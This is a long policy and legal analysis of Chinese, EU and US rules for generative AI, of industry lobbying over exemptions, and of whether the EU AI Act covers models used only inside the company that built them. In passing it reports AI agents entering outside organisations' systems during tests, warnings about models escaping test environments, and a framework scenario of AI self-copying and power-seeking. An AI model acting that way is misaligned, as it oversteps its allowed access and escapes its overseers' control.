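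The standard is formally a recommendation, as the "T" in its number indicates. PAI's *China GB/T45654-2025 (Generative AI Security Standard)*, an entry in a database of AI rules, classes it as guidance. But according to the standard's own introduction, it supports filing and registration, so a company that needs a filing would be unwise to treat it as optional. Its American translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubt that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so often. Alibaba's cloud business, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped draft the standard, so they at least know its requirements well.

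### What China has added since 2023

China has no general AI law comparable to the EU's AI Act. Its rules are spread across separate laws, regulations and mandatory standards for particular kinds of technology, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls this a "small-incision" approach, in which regulators write a narrow rule for each new problem, adding to older laws on cybersecurity, data and privacy. The state planning agency wants to speed up work on a general law, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree.

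Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content. Some labels are explicit, such as a line of text on a picture, and others are implicit, such as machine-readable data in the file. These duties are binding, and PAI lists the technical standard for the labels, GB 45438-2025, as mandatory. The duties add to Article 12 of the Interim Measures, which already required labels on images and video.

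The amended Cybersecurity Law has been in force since 1 January 2026. It put AI governance into national legislation for the first time, including ethics rules, risk assessment and infrastructure for training data, according to the blog post *China's AI Governance Surge* (2026). As a statute, it ranks above the Interim Measures, but the topics the post names are broad, and companies still have to consult the regulations and standards for specific requirements.

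In April 2026 the CAC and four other departments issued binding rules, effective in July, on human-like services such as companion chatbots that imitate a friend or partner. According to *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026), providers must manage security from a service's launch to its closure and may not pass users' conversations to third parties. Chambers reports that a companion service needs a security assessment once it reaches a threshold such as one million registered users, and that app stores must check compliance before listing it. The threshold depends on the number of users, not on the model's capability.

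The policy on AI agents comes closer to the concerns behind the EU's rules on systemic risk. Agents plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In May 2026 the CAC, the state planner and the industry ministry named "operational loss of control" as a security risk of agents. They told developers to get better at detecting, interrupting and recovering from improper behaviour, and wanted users to keep the final decision. A Reuters report in The Standard calls the document both a policy and rules. It looks more like an instruction to improve than a set of duties that an inspector could check, because it doesn't define how much improvement is enough.

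China has begun to draft a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents. Brian Tse of the research group Concordia AI told Reuters it would be the first of its kind in the world. Providers would have to meet the standard only once it took effect.

Loss of control also appears in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which experts produced under the CAC's guidance in 2024 and expanded in 2025. The 2025 version describes a scenario in which AI makes a sudden leap in intelligence, acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power. The Framework is guidance, and it attaches no test or penalty to this scenario. The same is true of the practice guides from the cybersecurity standards committee TC260, including its May 2026 guidelines on AI ethics. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes such guides as practical advice without binding force.

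In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao sees the recent measures on ethics, agents and human-like services as a move from general principles to detailed, risk-based rules. That is true for companion chatbots, but China has so far mostly described the dangers of the most capable models rather than regulating them in detail.

### Three cases at the border

If an American company lets users in mainland China sign up for its chatbot, it is offering a service to the public there, and the Measures apply even if the company has no office or server in China. If the service does not comply, the CAC has agencies inside China take "technical measures" under Article 20, most obviously blocking the service. This does not require the company's cooperation.

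It is less clear whether the rules apply if the company turns away Chinese users and the student disguises her location to get in. It is hard to say that a company is providing a service to people it tries to keep out. The authorities can block the site either way, so the answer makes little practical difference.

An American company that wanted to comply would find it awkward to apply, because providers apply through their local cyberspace office and a company without a Chinese establishment has no obvious one. If it sets up a business in China, Article 23 also subjects it to foreign investment laws. MoFo Tech's *AI Trends For 2026* says that a "local-first" principle governs public AI services in China in practice.

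China's rules do not exclude all foreign brands. According to a November 2026 headline on the site that carries Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026), "Apple Intelligence" has completed filing for use on Apple's tablets and laptops.

Suppose a start-up in Hangzhou builds a homework helper that sends pupils' questions to an American model. The start-up offers the service to the public, so it is the provider and all the duties fall on it. It cannot use the simpler local registration, which is only for applications that call a filed model. It would need its own national filing, which would be difficult because it has never seen the model's training data and the American developer has little reason to show it. Under the standard, assessors sample at least 4,000 items of that data, and Article 19 lets officials demand an account of where it came from.

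The Measures don't expressly ban foreign models, but they make it far easier to use a Chinese model that someone else has already filed. A start-up could run an open-weight foreign model in China and retrain it until its answers passed, but the model's developer would still have to disclose enough about the original training data.

If a bank in Shenzhen uses a foreign model to summarise reports for its analysts and no customer sees the output, Article 2 exempts the bank, and it needs no filing under the Measures. It must still obey the general laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, which may matter a good deal if the reports contain customers' details and the model runs abroad.

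It is less clear whether the exemption also protects the company that sells the model to the bank, because the Measures define "provider" and "user" but not "the public". Article 22 counts organisations as users and programming interfaces as a way of providing a service, so a developer that sells access to hundreds of Chinese companies looks much like a public provider. But the exemption for internal use would be of little use if every developer had to file before supplying a model for it. A contract with a single bank is probably outside the Measures. A developer whose interface is open to any company that registers would take a considerable risk by assuming that it is outside them too.

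### How the Chinese and EU rules differ

| | EU rules for general-purpose models | China's Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties | Placing a model on the EU market | Offering a service to the mainland public |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Providers of the most capable models, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Providers of services that can sway opinion or mobilise people |
| Main concern | What the model is able to do | What the service writes or shows |
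| Official check before launch | None, though providers must notify the most capable models | Security assessment and filing |
| Foreign companies | Same duties, plus a representative in the EU | Same duties, and blocking if they do not comply |
| Publishing weights without a service | Covered, with exemptions for open-source models | Probably not covered |

EU and Chinese rules can treat the same model very differently. Suppose a developer sells a very capable model only to a few engineering firms, which use it to design turbines. In the EU the model is on the market, and if it exceeds the compute threshold, its developer must test it for systemic risks. In China it probably needs no filing, because the public never uses it. A cheap chatbot that gives clumsy answers about Taiwan would have light duties in the EU, if any, but might never get through a filing in China.

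Chinese officials have the advantage of seeing a service before the public does, whereas the EU lets a provider release its model without approval and checks afterwards. But a Chinese filing starts only when a company wants to launch, and by then the company may have used the model internally for months. The EU's duty to notify can apply before training begins. On paper, the AI Office should therefore hear about a new frontier model earlier than the CAC does, although it cannot veto the release.

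China's filing tests focus on content more than capability, but Chinese officials worry about capability too. In September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape their test environments and attack outside systems. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that an institute under the industry ministry is building a safety benchmark with six dimensions, including content, robustness and privacy, and that it includes attempts to get round a model's safeguards. The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the filing standard, so it may be a better test for the risks already listed rather than a test for new ones.

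### Which developers the rules affect

OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China. OpenAI began blocking access to its API from there in 2024, and in 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies abroad that Chinese firms control. Neither developer has to pass the CAC's tests or has reason to train its models with them in mind. The Interim Measures can keep services based on American frontier models out of the country, but they do not change how anyone builds those models.

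These companies would probably have stayed out of mainland China even without any rules on generative AI, because of their own policies and China's older internet controls. OpenAI launched ChatGPT more than eight months before the Measures took effect and never opened it to mainland users.

Chinese developers, by contrast, want the home market, where more than 700 million people used generative AI by the end of June 2026, according to a report by China's internet information centre cited by ABC Color. To reach those users, they have to file their services. etnet's *【ＡＩ】網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案，適用榮耀、小米、階躍手機* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the CAC announced filings for AI services on phones from Honor, Xiaomi and the model developer StepFun.

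Filing affects which websites these companies can use for training data, what they teach their models to refuse and when they can launch. American developers face no comparable requirement at home, and the EU's rules give providers more freedom over when to release a model.

Some of this influence probably extends abroad, even though the rules cover only services in mainland China. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and a company in Brazil that downloads such a model also gets whatever its training has taught it to say or avoid about Chinese politics. Keyword filters and user monitoring remain on the developer's servers, but the national standard applies its 90 per cent mark to the model's own output, which depends on the weights. The influence may not carry over if the Brazilian company retrains the model, or if the Chinese developer publishes a different version from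 the one it filed.

A Chinese developer that published a dangerous model's weights but ran no public service in China would probably not need to file under the Measures, because publishing weights is not obviously a service that generates content for the public. Export controls on AI technology that the government proposed in October 2026, reported in UDN's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記*, may close part of this gap.

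## What industry asked to be exempted from, and what it got

Several gaps in the EU and Chinese rules match what companies wanted while officials were drafting the rules. For example, the EU's duties do not apply to a model that its developer keeps off the market, an exemption Microsoft requested in 2023. The match alone does not prove that Microsoft caused the exemption, because officials may have had their own reasons for it.

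Most of the published evidence is about contact between companies and officials. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), a study by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023: 84 with industry and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Companies had more chances to persuade the Commission than anyone else did, but evidence that they influenced it is harder to find. Showing influence would take a specific request in a dated document, followed by a change to the text of the rules that officials had no other obvious reason to make.

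### OpenAI and the high-risk label

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act put its heaviest duties on high-risk AI systems and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. In 2022 EU lawmakers considered extending the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems, which would have classed a model like GPT-3 as high-risk regardless of how customers used it.

OpenAI sent its objections to EU officials in a seven-page white paper in September 2022, two months before it launched ChatGPT. TIME obtained the paper through freedom-of-information requests, and Perrigo (2023) published it in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk by itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. It wanted lawmakers to drop an amendment covering systems whose text or images a person might mistake for human work. It also wanted to exempt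 minor uses in employment and education, such as drafting a job description, and to update its models for safety reasons without waiting for officials to assess them.

The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and added an exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign network. This text was Parliament's position for the negotiations that followed, although Perrigo calls it final. The 2024 Act kept both results in substance. It does not class a general-purpose model as high-risk in itself, and Article 6 exempts systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks.

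The white paper is good evidence of what OpenAI wanted, but weaker evidence that OpenAI caused the change. Google and Microsoft had already made the same argument. The Commission's original proposal already classified AI by its use, so OpenAI was defending the existing design against an addition. OpenAI was new to Brussels, where its staff first met Commission officials in June 2022. It told TIME that it wrote the paper because policymakers had asked for its views.

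Instead of the high-risk label, Parliament gave "foundation models", the term then used for general-purpose models, a separate and shorter list of duties. The list still covered OpenAI, which supported the separate category.

### The fight over foundation models in 2023

Parliament, the member governments and the Commission negotiated the final Act in private in the second half of 2023. Companies sent governments detailed papers, some of which Corporate Europe Observatory later obtained from Sweden. Google wanted the rules to cover only the most capable models, and only when customers used them for high-risk purposes. Microsoft wanted lawmakers to remove references to independent experts and to exempt models that were not on the market. Meta submitted a 134-page table comparing its own wording with that of the three EU institutions, article by article.

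All three companies opposed a duty to disclose copyrighted training material, but the Act requires every provider to publish a summary of its training content. Microsoft had more success on the use of independent experts, because the Act lets providers test their models themselves.

The Act also includes the exemption Microsoft requested for models that are not on the market, but this could well be because the Commission had designed the Act as product law, which normally applies when a company offers a product. However, Parliament's draft would also have applied when a company put a model into service, which could have included the company's own use of the model. So the exemption was not inevitable, and Microsoft's request may have helped.

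Germany, France and Italy then went further than most of the companies had. At a meeting on 9 November, they opposed any rules for foundation models, and Parliament's representatives left two hours early, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). The three governments' joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), proposed what Verfassungsblog (2023) quotes as "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish a *model card*, a document explaining how a model works and what its limits are. Sanctions could follow only after repeated breaches, as Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* reported.

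The law would still have covered applications. *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023) gives the example of OpenAI, whose ChatGPT app would have been subject to the Act while its underlying GPT-4 model would not.

Two start-ups had close ties to the French and German governments. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was a co-founder and adviser of Mistral and led its lobbying. He wrote that the proposed rules would in effect prohibit European language models, and he helped organise an open letter against the rules from 150 European companies. The German government enthusiastically supported Aleph Alpha, which had funding from SAP and Bosch.

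Taylor Wessing attributes the three governments' change of position to pressure from national AI companies. That is plausible for France and Germany, where the companies' demands and access to government are well documented. But both governments already wanted a domestic AI industry for economic reasons, and Italy joined them even though it had no comparably prominent developer.

The governments lost on their main demand. The December 2023 agreement imposed binding duties on all providers of general-purpose models, with fines for breaches. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) went too far in concluding that Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the large American companies had "undermined" the Act, since the three governments had wanted far less regulation. The start-ups did benefit from the exemptions for open-source models and from the compute threshold, which kept most smaller developers out of the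 strictest class.

Mistral's argument to lawmakers that lighter rules would give Europe an alternative to the American companies also looked weaker soon afterwards. In February 2024 the company announced a partnership with Microsoft and a new flagship model whose weights it did not publish.

### Changes to the Code of Practice

Much of the remaining detail went into the Code of Practice. The Code is voluntary, so the drafters needed the large developers to sign it, which gave those companies a different way to influence it. In early 2025 Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its participation.

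Developers also had better access to the drafters. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* describes separate workshops for the companies the Code would cover. Fifteen of the invited companies, nearly half, were American. The other 350 or so organisations mostly attended large online meetings, where they submitted questions in advance and could not unmute themselves. Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. They did in the process as a whole, but they could not attend the developers' workshops.

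The most specific evidence of influence concerns discrimination. The second draft of the Code listed "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the systemic risks that every signatory had to assess. Google and Microsoft sent governments papers that asked, in identical wording, for this assessment to become optional, and the third draft made it optional.

The sequence fits the campaigners' account well, although identical wording shows only that the two companies coordinated or copied from a common source. There was also a respectable legal argument for the change. The Act requires the risk to be specific to the most advanced models, and a much weaker model can discriminate against job applicants on a large scale. The drafters might have accepted that argument regardless of who made it.

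The copyright commitments weakened between the same two drafts. Signatories would no longer have to carry out "due diligence" on other companies' data sets and would only have to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about them. Developers had argued that the earlier wording reversed the burden of proof in copyright law. According to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025), the final Code still has five copyright measures, including one on respecting opt-outs when collecting text from the web.

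In March 2025, a group of members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act, including Brando Benifei, wrote to the Commission that drafts of the Code were diluting the Act (ANSA, *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech*, 2025). The US mission to the EU also sent a letter, opposing the Code (Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, 2025), which makes it hard to separate the companies' influence from Washington's.

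The companies did not get everything they wanted. Microsoft had tried to keep independent experts out of the Act altogether, but the final safety chapter normally requires signatories to let independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models. The chapter makes exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for cases where no qualified evaluator is available.

A day after the code of practice was published, Meta, Google and OpenAI had not decided whether to sign it, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector’s major players*. Google and OpenAI later signed, and by early August 2025 about two dozen companies had signed all three chapters, including IBM and Aleph Alpha but no Chinese developers.

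Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it said went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. This suggests xAI was more concerned about limits on its training data than about having to test for catastrophic risks. Declining to sign all or part of the code did not exempt either company from the Act.

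### The 2025 campaign for a pause

In the summer of 2025 European companies tried to delay the Act itself. Start-ups including the video company Synthesia and the coding company Lovable asked the EU in an open letter to pause enforcement. Days later a larger group, with signatories from Mistral, Mercedes-Benz and Siemens Energy, made the same request in a second letter, according to a news report carried by BeBeez. This group proposed a two-year pause for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had said earlier that year that Europe's main problem was its fragmented market and slow adoption of AI, not regulation, according to Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*.

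The Commission refused at first, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2025. In November, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules as part of the Digital Omnibus.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares the proposal with industry's submissions. DigitalEurope, a trade association whose members include the large American companies, wanted the high-risk rules delayed until at least 12 months after the technical standards were ready. Meta wanted to pause implementation and enforcement of the entire Act. The Omnibus, as adopted in July 2026, delayed the high-risk rules but did not change the duties for the most capable models, as Constantin also notes in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (2026).

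The technology industry increased its spending on EU lobbying from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025, but there was another obvious reason to delay the high-risk rules. European standards bodies had missed their deadlines, so companies would have had to comply without the standards meant to explain the rules. The Commission might have postponed them even without any lobbying.

Another proposal in the Commission's package could matter more to frontier developers. It would let companies treat AI training as a *legitimate interest* under data-protection law, so they could use personal data without asking for consent unless people object. The two campaign groups found that almost every company and trade association had lobbied for such a change. The proposal was not among the amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026.

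### How China's draft changed in three months

China's internet regulator, the CAC, published a draft of its generative-AI rules in April 2023 and the final Interim Measures in July. Most of the changes made the rules easier to meet.

The draft covered anyone who "develops and uses" generative AI products to serve the public in China. The final text omits "develops", as PwC's *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) points out, and adds an express exclusion for organisations that research, develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. The words "to the public" were already in the draft that PwC quotes, although The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* treats them as an addition.

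The final rules softened the duties on accuracy. The draft would have required providers to "ensure" the quality of their training data, but they now need only take effective measures to improve it. They must also reduce harmful false information, rather than prevent all false information as the draft required. No developer could have met that requirement, because every language model sometimes produces false statements.

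The CAC also dropped a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced illegal content. The China Project notes that the deadline would have heavily burdened open-source developers, who might have had to keep retraining old versions. The CAC removed specific fines and a requirement to verify users' real names as well, although Slaughter and May's *Full steam ahead* (2023) points out that authorities can still impose fines under other laws.

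A few changes made the rules stricter. Providers must now report illegal content to the authorities, and Article 20 gave the CAC the power to have services from abroad blocked. Chinese developers therefore gained more from the revision than American ones did.

It is much less clear who brought about the changes. The China Project thinks the softer wording was "likely" a result of consultation with industry, but this is an inference, not a report of what any company requested. It places more weight on the ministries. The CAC, whose main concern is control of information, issued the draft alone, but the final text also carries the names of the state planning agency and the science ministry, which have an interest in promoting the industry. Pressure also came from the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, which two weeks after the draft appeared called for attention to the development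 of general AI as well as to its risks.

Chinese legal scholars publicly criticised the draft, particularly its requirement that training data be truthful. Companies can also shape the concepts that regulators use. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, traced the official term "deep synthesis" to the technology company Tencent, which promoted it as a more favourable name for deepfakes. The regulator later used the term in the title of its 2022 rules on synthetic media.

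Lobbying is harder to trace in China because outsiders rarely see the documents. The CAC invited comments on the draft but did not publish the ones it received. The EU has a register of lobbyists, and TIME obtained OpenAI's white paper through EU laws on access to documents. China has no comparable register, and its ministries settle their differences in private. It is therefore hard to judge from the lack of published evidence how much lobbying took place.

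### Vetoes, pre-emption and campaign money in the United States

Companies came closest to a complete exemption in California, where most American frontier developers are based. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and face lawsuits from the state if they caused catastrophic harm.

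OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued in a letter that Congress should set such rules and that the bill would drive engineers out of California. Anthropic first wanted amendments, notably to limit the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. After legislators adopted many of them, Anthropic told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models, regardless of how people used them, while smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. His reasoning resembles the companies' argument for regulating uses instead of models. But the former House speaker Nancy Pelosi and prominent researchers such as Fei-Fei Li had also objected to the bill, so the companies were not solely responsible for the veto. A year later he signed SB 53,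 a lighter transparency law, which Anthropic endorsed. It too applies only to the largest models, which makes his stated reason for the veto less convincing.

Companies then turned to *pre-emption*, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. OpenAI proposed it to the White House in March 2025. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but on 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried and failed to use the annual defence bill that autumn. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so developers still had to obey the laws during any lawsuits.

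Both sides also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored a state law on frontier models. Meta created its own political funds. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These sums show how much the donors care about regulation, but they are not evidence that any legislator changed a vote.

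Some developers now support mandatory rules, but they differ on which level of government should make them. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed New York's law when the governor signed it in December 2025, and repeated their call for a federal one. A federal law could add to the state rules or replace them with weaker ones, so a company can sincerely support regulation and still campaign for pre-emption.

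In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. He wanted Washington to mediate safety talks between competitors or permit them under a narrow waiver from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between rivals. Constantin observes that much of Amodei's proposal was already binding in the EU, which Amodei did not mention.

### Reasons for the exemptions, and the replies

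Companies complain first about duplication. A bank that uses a model to decide on loans must already follow banking law, data-protection law and rules against discrimination. If lawmakers also regulate the model, several authorities may examine the same decision, perhaps with conflicting definitions. In the United States, a developer could also face fifty different state laws. Regulating the bank's use of the model seems simpler, since the same model may do no harm in a crossword app.

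The counterargument is that the bank cannot examine a model that another company built. It has not seen the training data and cannot repair a flaw in the weights. If the law covers only the bank, the company best able to prevent the harm has no duty to do so. Axel Voss, a conservative German member of the European Parliament, had warned against putting too many activities in the high-risk class. Yet he too rejected the three governments' paper, because he thought even minimal self-regulation would need the transparency and security duties Parliament was proposing.

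Cost is a stronger argument for exempting small firms. Suppose compliance costs every provider €3 million a year. A start-up with revenue of €30 million would spend 10 per cent of it on compliance, while a company with revenue of €30 billion would spend 0.01 per cent. Rules that treat both alike protect the larger company from competition. This is a good reason to exempt the start-up, as the EU largely did, but not to exempt the larger company.

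European companies add that strict rules at home would leave them further behind American and Chinese rivals. *Towards innovation-open AI-regulation* (2023), a position paper from German industry, calls for measured rules on how AI is used, with little administrative burden. But the AI Act also binds foreign developers that sell in Europe, so it gives those rivals no advantage there. The argument is stronger for other markets, where a rival that avoids the EU can release a model without the cost of complying with the Act.

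On security, OpenAI's white paper warned that waiting for official assessment could delay an urgent safety fix, and that a regulator's archive of detailed test results would be an attractive target for spies. American opponents of state laws also fear losing ground to China. These concerns are serious, but officials can address the first two without exempting anyone. The EU requires no approval before an update, and providers file their most sensitive documents confidentially. Opponents who cite China do not distinguish between rules that cost a lot to follow and rules that cost little, and a duty to secure model weights against theft would serve national security.

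### Requests, results and effects

The exemptions that matter most for frontier models cover models that companies do not release to the public. Many of the other concessions helped smaller firms or sellers of high-risk applications.

| Who wanted what | Result | Effect on frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2022: no high-risk label for general-purpose systems | Granted, with separate duties for models | Lighter duties |
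| Microsoft, 2023: no duties for models kept off the market | Largely granted | Removed from the law while off the market |
| Google, Microsoft and Meta, 2023: no copyright disclosure | Refused; providers must publish a summary | None |
| France, Germany and Italy, 2023: self-regulation only | Refused, but the Act has exemptions for open-source models | Little; mainly helped smaller firms |
| Google and Microsoft, 2025: discrimination optional in the Code | Granted | Slightly lighter commitments for signatories |
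| European companies and Meta, 2025: pause the AI Act | Granted only for high-risk systems | Model duties unchanged; mainly helped sellers and users of high-risk systems |
| China, 2023: no company's request is public | In-house development and use excluded; accuracy duties softened | In-house models removed; lighter duties for public services |
| OpenAI, Google and Meta, 2024: stop SB 1047 | Vetoed; a lighter law followed in 2025 | Removed for a time, then lighter duties |
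| OpenAI and investors, 2025: federal pre-emption of state laws | Failed twice in Congress; executive order against state laws | No direct exemption |

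## Models used only inside the company that built them

Microsoft's request to exempt models kept off the market matters because developers usually use their best models in-house before selling them. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it in 2023. In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a chapter of a legal commentary, Pistillo (2026) finds the same practice in developers' documents from 2026. Anthropic let its staff use several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 during late training, "with increasingly broad uptake as time went on", and made substantial use of Opus 4.7 in-house before releasing it. In its document on GPT-5.5, OpenAI mentions internal use of a version that was not yet final.

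METR, a research group that tests AI models, estimated in early 2026 that developers' internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. A rule that starts to apply on release would therefore reach a typical frontier model about two months late, and would never reach a model the company kept for internal use.

Companies use these models for many kinds of work, including legal drafting and personnel matters, but their use in AI research worries safety researchers most. Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, improved the training of the models it ran on. OpenAI aimed to build an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028, and it announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. Safety researchers fear that models will design their successors faster than people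 can check the results. A regulator who sees only released products would not see this happening.

Unreleased models can also do harm outside the company. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had entered Hugging Face's systems during a test, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations. Both companies told the European Commission before they told the public, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (The Indian Express). *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's technical report, which attributes the "broadest confirmed role" in the Hugging Face incident to an "internal-only research model".

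It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers a model used only inside the company that built it. Article 2(1)(a) applies to providers who place AI systems (finished applications built on models) or general-purpose models on the EU market. It also applies to providers who put systems into service, but it does not mention putting models into service. There are fairly strong arguments that the Act covers in-house systems, but its duties on catastrophic risk apply to models.

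### In-house systems

Under Article 3(11), a provider puts a system into service when it supplies the system for first use to a customer or "for own use in the Union". A company in California that gives engineers in its Dublin office an in-house coding agent seems to meet this definition, even if nobody outside the company uses the agent.

Article 2(1)(b) also leads to the same result. It covers *deployers* in the EU, meaning organisations or people who use an AI system under their own authority, and does not require them to have got the system from someone else. Pistillo concludes that it could cover the EU staff of a foreign developer.

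Article 2(1)(c) also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU. The agent could run entirely in California, and the Act might still apply if the company sent the agent's research results to its staff in Dublin to use.

Read literally, this provision has almost no limit. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that one AI-generated item from the United States, shared on social media in Europe, could bring its provider within the Act. The Commission has said in guidance on transparency that incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use should not be enough on its own. That would not exempt a company that deliberately sends results to its own office in Europe.

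These arguments all concern systems, and by themselves they would add few duties, because the Act's duties for systems depend mostly on what people use them for. An in-house system that ranks job applicants will be high-risk once the rules for high-risk systems apply. A company that used the same system to help design its next frontier model would have almost no duties for that use, because AI research is not on the list of high-risk uses. Covering the system matters mainly because it may be a way to cover the model inside it.

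### In-house models

The simplest argument for covering the model is that a company places it on the market by giving it to its own staff. The Act's definition requires a commercial activity, which the Commission's guide to product law describes broadly as providing goods in a business context. Pistillo therefore thinks the definition could include use within a company's own business, but he doubts a court would accept this. This reading would remove most of the difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service. It is also far from the ordinary meaning of the words, since a baker who eats his own bread has not put it on the market.

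Pistillo prefers an argument from Recital 97, which says a model "should be considered to be placed on the market" when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Frontier developers almost always have to build a model into a system before their staff can do much with it. If in-house use puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market, and the duties for general-purpose models apply.

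But under the same recital, the model duties should not apply where a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for a product or service supplied to others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes this exception only in a footnote, although it limits his argument considerably. A model that drafts minutes for the finance department would be exempt even if the company had built it into a system and put that system into service.

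The sentence also implies that the duties can apply when the internal work is essential to a product. The European Commission reads it this way. Its *General FAQ* extends the duties to models "used for internal processes essential for providing a product or service to third parties", and its guidelines give such use as an example of placing a model on the market. This is a better basis for covering in-house models than integration into a system, because it depends on what the company uses the model for. A model that helps build the next commercial chatbot, for example, is clearly connected to the market.

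The main legal objection, as with the copyright duty, is that a recital cannot create a duty by itself. *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a guide by the law firm Bird & Bird, states the orthodox position that the Act applies to a model's provider only if someone has placed the model on the market within the meaning of Article 3(9). Pistillo cites a 1989 judgment in which the Court of Justice held that a recital may help interpret a rule. Yet he puts the Act's text first when he discusses Recital 109, which seems to exempt anyone who merely uses a model for scientific research. He objects that this exemption would depart from the text of Article 2(6). A developer could make the same objection to his use of Recital 97.

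He also argues that leaving out in-house general-purpose models, and the systems built on them, would be absurd, because the Act would then cover in-house systems built on weaker, specialised models but miss the most capable ones. This is a good reason to amend the Act but a weaker one to read the present text differently, because the legislators mentioned "putting into service" for systems and left it out for models in the same sentence.

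### What the lifecycle duties add

The Code of Practice appears to cover models used only inside the company that built them. Signatories promise to assess systemic risks throughout a model's lifecycle, including before it reaches the market, and to continue developing or using the model only if the risks are acceptable. Their reports to the AI Office must describe how they use the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

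Pistillo warns against confusing what a provider must do before release if the Act covers its model with whether the Act covers a model that the provider does not release. If a company starts training a model in January and sells it in the EU in October, the Commission would say that the lifecycle duties applied from January. But if the company never sells the model, those duties do not by themselves bring the model within the Act.

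While a model is being trained, nobody outside the company can tell whether it will be released in Europe or kept in-house, and the company may change its mind. A developer that expects to release the model there would be unwise to ignore the duties until then, but one that has firmly decided to keep it in-house can argue that they will never apply.

An "internal-only" model could also fall under the Act if it is an unreleased research version of a model that the company already sells in Europe, because the Commission counts a developer's later training as work on the same model. OpenAI called the model in the Hugging Face incident internal-only, but that does not show whether it shares a training run with one of the company's products.

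### The two research exclusions

The arguments against covering these models rest mainly on Articles 2(6) and 2(8), which apply to both models and systems. Article 2(6) concerns research that uses a model, while Article 2(8) concerns work on the model itself before it is placed on the market or put into service.

Article 2(6) excludes models and systems "specifically developed and put into service" solely for scientific research and development. On Pistillo's narrow reading, a general-purpose model that employees use for both experiments and marketing copy does not qualify, because research is not its sole purpose. Recital 25 adds that other systems used in research remain subject to the Act, and it distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research.

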